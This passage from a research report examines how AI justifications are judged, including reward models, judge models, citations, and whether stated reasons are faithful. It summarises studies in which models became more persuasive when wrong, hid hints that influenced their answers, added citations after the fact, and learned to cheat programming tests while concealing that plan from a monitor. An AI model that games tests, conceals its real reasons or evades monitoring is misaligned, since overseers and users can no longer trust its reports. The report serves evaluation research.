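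Wen and colleagues defended their choices as realistic in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that shortening texts is common when developers have little computing power, and that people with limited time can't check a long article either. But the evaluators had the full text, even if they couldn't read all of it in three minutes, so the reward models had less information than the people they were supposed to imitate.

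The critics' results change the likely explanation for why the evaluators accepted more wrong answers, but not the fact that they did. On the reading task, the experiment shows what happens when the reward comes from a judge who can't see the sources, so it is weak evidence about training in which the judge can see them. However, the critics did not repeat the study with people. A model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong, and detecting this requires human verdicts on its wrong answers.

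The programming result is better supported. The length limit cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

Model judges can also reward persuasion. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against judges that reason before giving a score. With enough training, even the small Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that earned high scores from stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A higher score from a more capable judge therefore doesn't guarantee better reasons.

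### Citations as decoration

People also reward citations that don't support the claims they're attached to. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared two anonymous answers from models with web search, and estimated how features of an answer correlated with winning.

Answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, a model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, where 0 means no association. One extra unit of either kind, on the study's normalised scale, gives an answer about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with winning.

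These results are correlations, and answers with many citations may have won votes because they were also more thorough. The checking model may also have labeled some supporting citations irrelevant, which could make the two coefficients look more alike. But a user who votes after a quick read has seen the links and probably hasn't opened them, so irrelevant citations likely have some effect. A developer who trained a model on these votes would reward it for adding links, with hardly any extra reward for links that support the text.

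Explanations have mixed effects in experiments where people judge or answer questions. The participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* earned a bonus for each correct judgment, yet they accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models could persuade people about science questions even when arguing for false claims. People who learned the right answers during the experiment became harder to persuade. Most users of a benefits assistant get no such feedback, or get it months later in a letter about an overpayment.

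Explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people scored 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. With explanations, they agreed with more of the AI's right answers and corrected about 47% of its errors, up from 27.5% but still less than half. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text.

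### Right answers with wrong reasons

A model judge that scores justifications has to detect when a correct answer comes with a bad reason. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested this by asking ten models each to detect wrong explanations they had written on purpose. The average score was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which corresponds to about 79% agreement. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05.

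GPT-5's result doesn't necessarily mean it can't spot bad reasoning. It may have written explanations that were less wrong than the instructions required. The expected reply was always "yes", so a model that tends to say yes would do well without checking anything.

A companion test used correct answers with incomplete reasons, and the average there was −0.08, slightly worse than chance. The example in the instructions shows why such a test is hard to score. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete reason is that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. This doesn't prove that 11 is prime, but it rules out the other three options, which is enough to answer the question because one of the four must be right. A judge could reasonably call this reason complete. An evaluator therefore has to fix s, the standard of support, before testing whether judges notice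 missing support.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judge models, all released in 2025 or earlier. Each judge compared a correct answer with one containing an error the researchers had planted, picked the better answer, and briefly explained its choice. Another model checked whether the explanation identified the planted error. Most judges scored over 90% on most of the measures across the full set of questions, so Li and colleagues concentrated on two harder subsets.

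On the first, which contained 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, the share of right verdicts with a supporting explanation ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were small, and the true share for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be anywhere from 11% to 78%. GPT-4o-mini had a supporting explanation for 75% of its right verdicts, but it reached so few right verdicts that it got both the verdict and the explanation right on only about 20% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both right on 77%.

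The judges were worst at noticing missing qualifications. In 30 pairs from the second subset, the flawed answer left out an important condition, as GOV.UK Chat's opening answer about the heating payment did. The judges picked the complete answer between 33% and 57% of the time, and five of the seven picked it less than half the time. With so few pairs, most of these results are compatible with guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge on the subset as a whole, picked the complete answer in 37% of these pairs. An answer without conditions is often shorter and more definite, which may be why the judges often picked it.

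Another common fault is that judges fill gaps in the reasoning they assess. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model concluded that a system was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers, but left out the rule connecting these facts to the conclusion. A program for checking formal logic rejected the step, but the model judges passed it, presumably because they supplied the missing rule. The rule was among the puzzle's premises, so a court reviewing an official's reasons might also have overlooked the gap. In a test of strict deduction, though, a judge that supplies a missing rule credits the model with reasoning it didn't show.

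Judges have similar trouble with real students' mathematics. Every judge in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) severely misgraded at least 26% of the solutions. The paper examined such cases closely for Gemini 3 Pro and found that the model tended to accept roughly correct work, while human graders were stricter.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) raises the more basic concern that a judge who can't tell whether an answer is correct may not be able to tell whether its reasoning is sound either, since both depend on the same knowledge. This is often true in mathematics, because someone who can't follow a proof can't check its steps. It is less of a problem when the reasons come from documents. A person who knows nothing about benefits law can still see that a page on changing your address doesn't mention averaging.

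More capable judges may be harder to fool. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were less easily persuaded. But a judge that isn't persuaded by an argument in a single test may still be persuaded by a model that has had thousands of attempts to find arguments that work, as GPT-4.1 was.

### What a rater should see

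A rater scoring support needs the sources and enough time to use them. A rater with three minutes to read a long article is in much the same position as the reward models that never received the story. An evaluator can reduce the reading by asking the model to cite exact passages, provided the rater can also see the surrounding text and the rest of R, the set of admissible reasons. Otherwise, a model could score well by quoting selectively.

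A summary of the sources is a risky substitute for the sources themselves. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether model judges notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a later one has replaced. Every judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some runs the judges also received a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues had deleted half the entries from this record, so it wrongly listed the old standards in those entries as still in force.

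| Judge | Replaced standards caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the faulty record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms about old standards that a later document had updated without replacing. An evaluator who has to use a summary should therefore say how it was made and what it may lack.

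Raters should also have to give a reason for each verdict. Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge's stated reason was that the cited standard had been replaced, because otherwise a judge that flagged every old document would have scored well. A rater of AI answers could mark the passage that supports each claim and any step that fails. If she passes an answer but can't point to any supporting passage, the evaluator has good reason to discount her verdict.

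Other information is better hidden. A rater who knows that the answer is right may fill gaps in the argument without noticing, so she shouldn't see the answer key. She also doesn't need the model's name, its stated confidence or other raters' verdicts. Hiding the conclusion and asking her which answer the reasons favour can help too. This would catch the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 described what was wrong with a definition and then accepted it, but many justifications would give the conclusion away.

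Hiding the style of a justification is harder, because rewriting every text in plain language may change what it says. Instead, an evaluator can measure how much style affects the raters. She takes some justifications that support their answers and some that don't, prepares a plain and a polished version of each with the same content, and gives each rater only one of the two. Suppose the raters pass these shares (the numbers are again invented):

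| | Plain version | Polished version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons support the answer | 85% | 95% |
| Reasons do not support the answer | 20% | 45% |

If 70% of a system's answers have adequate support, these raters would give it a score of 65.5% for plain justifications and 80% for polished ones. The developer could gain 14.5 points by polishing the justifications without improving the reasons in them. An evaluator who knows this can retrain the raters, or at least avoid treating a gain of that size as evidence of better support.

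## The reason given and the reason that moved the system

A rater with every source in front of her can confirm that a justification supports its answer, but she can't tell from the text whether the stated reasons produced that answer. An assistant might rely on similar claims from its training to tell a carer that officials can average her earnings, and only then find a regulation that supports the answer. Its justification would be sound but not faithful, because the regulation played no part in producing the answer.

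### Two kinds of reason

A normative reason counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is what moved someone to act. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood because he knows the service will test it and notify him, and he can't be bothered to see a doctor. His wish for a test explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because a doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

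John has a motive without a good justification. The more important case for AI answers is a good justification that isn't the motive. Suppose a healthy student gives blood only to impress a friend. Patients need the blood, which is a strong normative reason to donate, but it isn't what moved her. That reason is enough to show she did the right thing. But to predict whether she will donate next month, when the friend is away, we need to know her motive.

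### The case for leaving motives aside

Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by an AI system's decisions need normative reasons, and that motivating reasons are usually unavailable anyway.

Tools for explaining models give a plausible account of a decision but don't reveal the process that led to it. One such tool, LIME, takes a single decision, such as a refusal to lend to an applicant called Steve, and fits a simple formula that gives the same result for him. The bank might then tell Steve that he would have got the loan with a higher income. But the formula is linear and matches the model only for cases close to Steve's, so another applicant's formula would have different weights.

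The second premise is that people are opaque too. A judge's written opinion may leave out what moved her, and she may not know it herself. The third is that appeal courts deal with this by reviewing the reasons she stated. They check whether those reasons are sound and whether she made legal errors, but not whether she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor.

The fourth premise is that people can trust things they don't understand. Scientists still don't fully know how paracetamol works, but doctors recommend it because trials and regulators give them good grounds to rely on it. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

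They add that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust in it. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. But if the system were opaque, the hospital might give every patient a sound medical reason for her place in the queue and never notice the rule about cars. It could find the rule by comparing patients who drive different cars, but only if somebody thought to check.

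Their main example is another organ queue. It holds 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. An algorithm puts the white patients in the first 50 places. Tom, who is Black, is 57th and asks why. A justification would have to mention considerations such as need, the likely success of a transplant and the years of life it would add, and these are hard to reconcile with Tom's place. Babic and colleagues suggest the hospital could possibly defend the order by saying that it drew lots and everyone had the same chance, though they think this is normally the wrong way to allocate organs.

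That defence works only if the hospital drew lots. A fair draw would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom would have strong reason to doubt that the hospital held one. Justifying a result by the process that led to it requires an accurate account of that process.

History also matters when a decision-maker changes its reasons between cases. In another example from Babic and colleagues, a hospital treats the sickest patients during a flu outbreak, finds that it has refused many Black patients, and switches to treating the poorest. Either rule might be defensible, and the final totals may look balanced. Someone who reads one justification at a time would never notice the switch. Babic and colleagues think the hospital should at least disclose and explain it.

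They also make an exception for bribery, which an appeal court would consider however good the judge's written reasons were. They want people, not machines, to produce the justifications. Their argument therefore gives little support for a model presenting its afterthoughts as its reasoning.

### A contrived reason for a census question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a Supreme Court majority found his choice reasonable on the evidence he had, but sent the matter back because his stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

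The court had an unusually full record, including more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Ross had begun working towards the question about a week after taking office, and there was no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights staff expressed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General. Ross's own department contributed heavily to their letter, and they later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

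*Chenery* would not have ruled out Ross's reason, because he gave it when he made the decision. The objection was that the reason had played almost no part in that decision.

The ruling is narrow. An official may start with a policy in mind, ask lawyers to find support for it, and have political motives that he doesn't mention. Judges normally look only at the stated explanation and the evidence behind it, and may inquire into motives only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Officials may therefore leave additional reasons unstated, but they may not give as their only reason one that had no real influence on the decision.

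Justice Thomas, joined by two others, objected that the court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an adequate reason was sincere. He feared that opponents of any controversial policy would now allege pretext and demand internal documents. That risk is serious, and it explains why the majority made the exception so narrow.

The majority replied that agencies have to give genuine reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinise them. Scrutinising a reason achieves little if the decision never depended on it. If critics had shown that the Justice Department didn't need the data, Ross's staff could have looked for another rationale, as they had done before.

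The case also shows that a ruling on pretext settles little, since the court never held that asking the question would be unlawful. The government first said that the census would go ahead without the question, but President Trump contradicted this two days later. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Holds the Line on Truth over Pretext* (2019) describes how he then dropped the question.

### Hidden factors in AI systems

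In *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Arvind Salem extends the worry about pretext to agencies that rely on AI. One of his examples is a model that Amazon built to choose between job applicants. It learned mostly from men's résumés and marked down any résumé containing the word "women's". Amazon tried to remove the bias, then abandoned the model because it could not rule out other biases.

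If a government agency used such a model, an official who adopted its recommendation could unknowingly rely on a factor that the law excludes. The model might add an accurate paragraph about the winning candidate's experience. Ross's staff knew they were looking for a rationale, but here everyone could be sincere, in which case a court looking for bad faith would find none.

Courts can't read officials' minds either, so they check that agencies followed proper procedures. Salem doubts that this will work for AI, because agencies have to rely on imperfect people but don't have to use AI. He adds that officials swear an oath, and that whistleblower protection and freedom-of-information laws encourage them to be candid. These safeguards are a real difference between officials and AI, but his point about necessity is weaker than it looks, because an agency that gives up its model goes back to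 relying on people whose motives are also hidden.

Models are also easier to test than judges, which weakens the comparison between them. Nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed, but an agency can do this with a model thousands of times. It can add "women's" to otherwise identical résumés and count how often the ranking changes, even when the vendor keeps the model's design and training data secret. Such tests don't give a complete history of a decision, but they can show that a factor mattered.

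### Laws that require the actual reasons

American lenders that refuse credit must be able to give the applicant their main reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her.

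The notice therefore has to report motivating reasons but doesn't need to offer normative ones, which is almost the reverse of what Babic and colleagues propose. The CFPB once explained that such notices help people correct lenders' mistakes, improve their credit and detect discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses a woman credit because of a stranger's debt, but tells her that her income is too low. Even if low income might have been a good reason to refuse her, she could spend a year trying to earn more and never dispute the debt.

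The actual reasons are not always a single list, even when the lender uses a simple formula. The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick them from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Take an applicant who scores 45 when the pass mark is 70 (the numbers are invented):

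| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Age of car | 5 | 15 | 24 |
| Payment history | 30 | 33 | 41 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 12 points for length of residence when she is compared with applicants who narrowly passed, but 19 points for the age of her car when she is compared with all applicants. Both comparisons are accurate, and the formula is fully disclosed. Anyone asking for the reason that moved the system therefore needs to specify which alternative result or person to compare her treatment with.

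The duty to give actual reasons survived several changes in 2025 and 2026, though with less official support. In 2022 the bureau had warned lenders that using a complex model was no excuse for failing to give specific reasons, even if the lender itself couldn't identify them, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains. The bureau withdrew that warning and a similar one from 2023 on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Withdrawing guidance didn't change the regulation, and the official commentary still requires the actual reasons. (Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new circular numbered 2026-03, but its content is so close to 2022-03 that he may have mistaken the number.)

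Further changes to the regulation took effect on 21 July 2026. The three major ones listed by the National Consumer Law Center don't change the rules on denial notices. Under one of them, the credit discrimination statute doesn't cover neutral practices that happen to harm a protected group. If that reading stands, a notice that accurately names such a practice will give applicants less to act on. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations challenged the changes in court on 29 October.

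The advocacy group Better Markets also sees gaps in bank supervision. It says new guidance from the regulator of national banks ignores the risk of AI models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). That would reveal the stranger's debt, but a long list of data doesn't show which item led to the refusal.

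European law also requires an account of how an automated decision was actually made. Scholars argued for years over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains a right to an explanation of such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed one in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data, which can be tested by experimenting on the model.

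### Citations added to an answer the model already had

Experiments of this kind can also test citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Attribution scores measure only whether the document supports the statement.

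Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The citation is faithful if the page informed the answer. If the model already had the answer and looked for a page to support it, Wallat and colleagues call the citation post-rationalised. The answer and citation look the same in both cases. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for sources, so their citations can't be faithful, however well they support the text.

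Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents. They gave it real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each and collected its cited answers. Next they took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that had not been the source. Then they asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence for the answer, so a model that used its sources properly should not cite the altered passage for it.

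The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers. When the phrase was in a randomly chosen passage, the model cited that passage in 116 of 936 such cases (12%). The rate was 57% when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper describes up to 57% of citations as post-rationalised, but that figure comes from one test with planted phrases and isn't a share of the model's ordinary citations. The test catches citations that are both wrong and unfaithful. It shows that the model often chose sources by matching words. The model probably did the same for many correct citations, which the test doesn't count.

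A more direct test would be to change the relevant fact in the cited document. For example, if an assistant cites a page for the Carer's Allowance earnings limit, an evaluator can alter the figure on the page and ask again. If the assistant still gives the old figure and cites the page, it is answering from memory. Wallat and colleagues proposed this test but did not run it.

### Good arguments for opposite answers

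The design follows earlier work on models' written reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added a bias to the prompt, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. This lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the bias, instead giving other reasons for the answer it favored.

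Models that reason at length before answering more often mention what influenced their answer, but they still often leave it out. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

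In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models, without hints, whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model consistently answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. Those arguments can't explain the answers, which apparently came from a bias towards yes. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%, but the rate was 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning.

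Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks almost perfect on the test with reversed questions and poor on the hint test. The hint test introduces a strong influence and checks whether the model reports it. The test with reversed questions detects only influences strong enough to make the model contradict itself, so a model that rarely contradicts itself may still have many influences it doesn't report.

When two answers contradict each other on a question of fact, at least one is false, and a grader with the sources can usually find the false step, but matters of judgment are harder. A model could argue for averaging one carer's earnings over four weeks and another's over twelve, each time choosing the period that suits an answer it already favours. Both arguments might pass every check in this report. A grader would have to compare many similar cases to discover that the stated principle didn't determine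 the answers, as with the hospital that changed its rule during the flu outbreak.

These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages are weak evidence about the models in use in late 2026. The September 2026 study of moral dilemmas included newer models but didn't measure faithfulness.

### When an afterthought is dishonest

Lawyers write briefs after taking a client's side, and nobody objects that the arguments aren't why they took that side. Judges know that a brief is advocacy, so they don't read it as an account of how the lawyer reached her view. She would still be dishonest if she misquoted a case or hid a binding one.

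A published proof also leaves out its history. The mathematician may have guessed the theorem from a computer search and tried three arguments that failed before finding one that worked. Readers aren't misled, because a valid proof guarantees its conclusion no matter how the author found it.

Suppose an assistant writes, "I checked the regulation and concluded that officials can average your earnings", when it had settled on the answer before finding the regulation. The sentence is false, even though the regulation supports the answer just as well as if the assistant had found it first. The assistant could truthfully have written, "The regulation supports this answer." An unfaithful justification misleads when it states or implies that its reasons produced the answer, and the harm is greater if the reader would rely on the answer differently after learning that they didn't.

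How an assistant found its justification often affects how much a reader should trust the answer, because most justifications fall short of proof. Suppose one assistant reads before it answers, and finds a supporting document for 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Another chooses its answer first and keeps searching for support, which it finds for 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a reader thought an answer had an even chance of being right, a supporting document from the first assistant should raise that to 80%, but the same document offered for the same answer by the second should raise it to only about 61%.

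Justifiability doesn't require a true account of how the system reached its answer, because a grader who has read everything in R, the set of admissible reasons, also weighs the documents that the assistant passed over. A user who sees only the reasons that the assistant chose to show her needs that account much more. She also needs it to predict the next answer or find out whether the system treats people like her unfairly.

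Calling the model itself dishonest is harder to justify. People lie when they say what they believe is false, but a model may have no access to what produced its answer, so its account can be wrong without being a lie. The charge is more plausible if the model cites one factor in its reasoning and another in its message to the user. A developer who knows that the explanations are often constructed after the fact, and still displays them under the heading "How I reached this answer", misleads users whatever the model knows. Babic and colleagues put little weight on motives, but they agree that a narrative is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads.

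### Rewarding reasons that look good

A score for justifications depends only on the text, so two identical justifications earn the same reward even if just one is faithful. Training on such a score can also discourage faithfulness when the real reason for an answer looks bad. A model that admits it followed the user's hint will probably score lower than one that follows the hint but cites a respectable source instead.

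The closest evidence comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote its plan to cheat in its hidden reasoning, and a weaker model used as a monitor caught it by reading that reasoning. When they also penalised the model for such plans, it cheated less at first. With more training, it went back to cheating but stopped mentioning it, so the monitor missed most cases.

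Unfaithful reasoning can also develop when nobody rewards good-looking reasons. Chen and colleagues trained a model in six environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and they rewarded the model only for giving that answer. It learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. The experiment on human approval by Wen and colleagues doesn't settle what causes unfaithful reasoning, because it measured how convincing the arguments were, not whether they were faithful.

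Rewarding justifications probably makes unfaithful ones more common, but this has not been established. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other for well-supported justifications as well. They would then give both copies the same hints and altered documents, and count how often each copy's justification named what had changed its answer. Until someone runs such a test, developers who reward justifications have good reason not to score the hidden reasoning, because penalising what it reveals could remove the evidence they would need to detect unfaithful justifications.

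## Whether aiming for justification costs accuracy

A model that learns to give defensible answers may also learn to give fewer correct ones. Some correct answers can't be defended to a particular checker, either because the admissible reasons don't support them strongly enough or because the checker can't follow the reasons that do. A model under pressure to be defensible will plausibly give up those answers, but whether this makes it correct less often depends on what it does instead.

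### Withholding an answer or replacing it

A service could release only the 74 justifiable answers from the invented table of 100. Its precision (the share of released answers that are right) would rise from 90% to 94.6%, since 70 of the 74 are right, but its coverage (the share of questions it answers) would drop from 100% to 74%.

Whether it is better to release only the justifiable answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1 point, silence 0 and a wrong answer −k, then releasing everything scores 90 − 10k and releasing only the justifiable answers scores 70 − 4k. The second score is higher when k is above about 3.3. k is probably above that for a wrong answer that leads a carer into a large debt, and probably below it for one about a library's opening hours.

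Now suppose the service has to answer every question and may give only justifiable answers. It must replace 26 of its answers. Twenty of those were correct, so if each question has only one correct answer, their replacements are wrong. The other six were wrong, and their replacements could be right. Accuracy therefore falls from 90% to at most 76%, so the argument for a trade-off applies to this service. The service that stays silent becomes less useful, but the answers it gives are more reliable.

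Both calculations assume the system starts from the same 100 answers, but having to support its answers might lead it to correct mistakes, and then it would start with more than 90 right. We can't tell from arithmetic which effect is larger, but psychologists have studied the same question in people for decades.

### Choices that are easy to defend

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked 372 marketing students to choose between products described by two features each. He promised some that their choices would stay confidential. He told the others that the class would evaluate their choices by name and might ask them to justify their decisions.

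In one set, a beer with a quality rating of 65 cost $1.90 and a beer rated 75 cost $2.80. Some students also saw a third beer, rated 75 and priced at $3.10. This gives people a reason to pick the $2.80 beer, which has the same rating as the third beer and a lower price. Other students saw a third beer rated 65 and priced at $2.20, which gives people the same kind of reason to pick the $1.90 beer.

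| Share choosing the $2.80 beer | Confidential | Open to the class |
|---|---|---|
| Third beer makes the $2.80 one look good | 67% | 87% |
| Third beer makes the $1.90 one look good | 57% | 53% |

The useless option shifted students' choices by 10 percentage points in private and by 34 points when they expected an evaluation. Averaged over two beers and two cars, its effect was about 17 points larger when they expected an evaluation.

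This experiment doesn't measure accuracy directly, because no beer is the correct choice. However, the third beer provides no information about the merits of the other two, so a student who changes her mind because of it is following the available arguments rather than her tastes. The effect may also be larger when people have more at stake. When students were asked how likely they were to have to justify their choices, those in the open group gave an average of only 4.2 out of 10, compared with 2.2 in the confidential group.

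Being easy to justify is also different from being safe from criticism. In a second study, 100 students predicted how a class would react to different choices. They thought picking a product that clearly beats another was easier to justify and less likely to attract criticism. They expected picking the middle option of three to attract less criticism but to be no easier to justify. Evaluation made middle options significantly more popular in a pilot study with 147 students, but not in the main study. A model that learns from a judge's complaints might therefore drift towards middle-ground answers that have no better support than the alternatives.

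### Explaining a preference

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings, which served as an approximate answer key. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams, and half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who didn't explain their tastes and 0.11 for those who did.

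A second experiment, with 243 students choosing college courses, had a similar result. Both the students who analysed their reasons and those who had to evaluate every feature of every course made choices that corresponded less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think that looking for reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to make their choices.

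Expert ratings are a doubtful standard for jam, since a student who enjoys a jam that experts rank low isn't wrong about enjoying it. The MIT Press Reader raises two more objections. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so their memories of the taste may have faded. In an early version of the experiment, students who explained each jam right after tasting it agreed with the experts more closely, but there were only five of them. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written. The worry about justification remains even if they did, because people who change a verdict to fit reasons they can put into words are giving up accuracy for justification.

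A related and more famous claim, that people choose better after being distracted than after deliberating, has done badly in later tests. In one early experiment, 60% of people who solved puzzles before choosing between four imaginary cars picked the best one, compared with 25% of those who spent the time deliberating. Many researchers couldn't reproduce this advantage. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they had deliberated or not. These experiments tested distraction rather than giving reasons, so they don't refute the jam study, but they are a good reason not to rely heavily on its surprising result from 49 students.

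### Managers who protect themselves

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a German public administration. They defined a defensive decision as one where someone passes over the best option for the organisation and chooses one that protects them from possible consequences. On average, managers reported that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Four fifths reported at least one, and 17% reported at least five.

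One example is a manager who hires consultants to recommend what she has already decided to do. If the plan fails, she can blame them. Their report adds a justification, but it costs money and doesn't change the decision. In other cases a manager gives up the option she thinks is best, as the service in the second calculation did.

The figures are rough. About 20,000 people in the administration manage staff, and superiors who expected embarrassing results may not have passed the survey on. Artinger and colleagues think this makes their estimate too low. But a decision with "a defensive component" might still have been the best one available. The survey also relies on each manager's own view of what was best. If some of those first choices were bad, having to defend the decision helped the organisation.

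In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) made a first attempt to estimate the cost of defensive decisions, and put the lost opportunities at 10.8% of annual revenue in one large organisation. They also gave 315 managers there hypothetical scenarios. Defensive choices became more common when it was unsafe to admit mistakes in the team and the leader also seemed inauthentic. The earlier survey also found that a major cause was teams looking for someone to blame after a failure. Much of this cost may therefore come from fear of punishment, which a workplace could reduce while still asking people for reasons.

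### Forecasters who answer for their reasoning or their results

Having to account for a decision can also improve it. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) treats accountability as a set of conditions, including who must answer to whom, for what, and under which rules. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability almost always influences decisions, but not always for the better, because people sometimes just adopt their audience's views.

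One of these conditions is whether people answer for how they reached a judgment or for how it turned out. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament. More than a thousand people estimated the probability of events such as Russia formally annexing more of Ukraine by a certain date. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned them to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither.

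Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who weren't. Those accountable for their results were more accurate than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Earlier laboratory studies had mostly found it better to judge people on their reasoning than on their results. In some, people who had to answer for results became more committed to failing projects or thought in less complex ways. Chang and colleagues point out that these experiments usually took a single session and used stable tasks, where following good practice reliably leads to good results. When conditions keep changing, recommended practice goes out of date, and someone judged on following it has little reason to try anything else.

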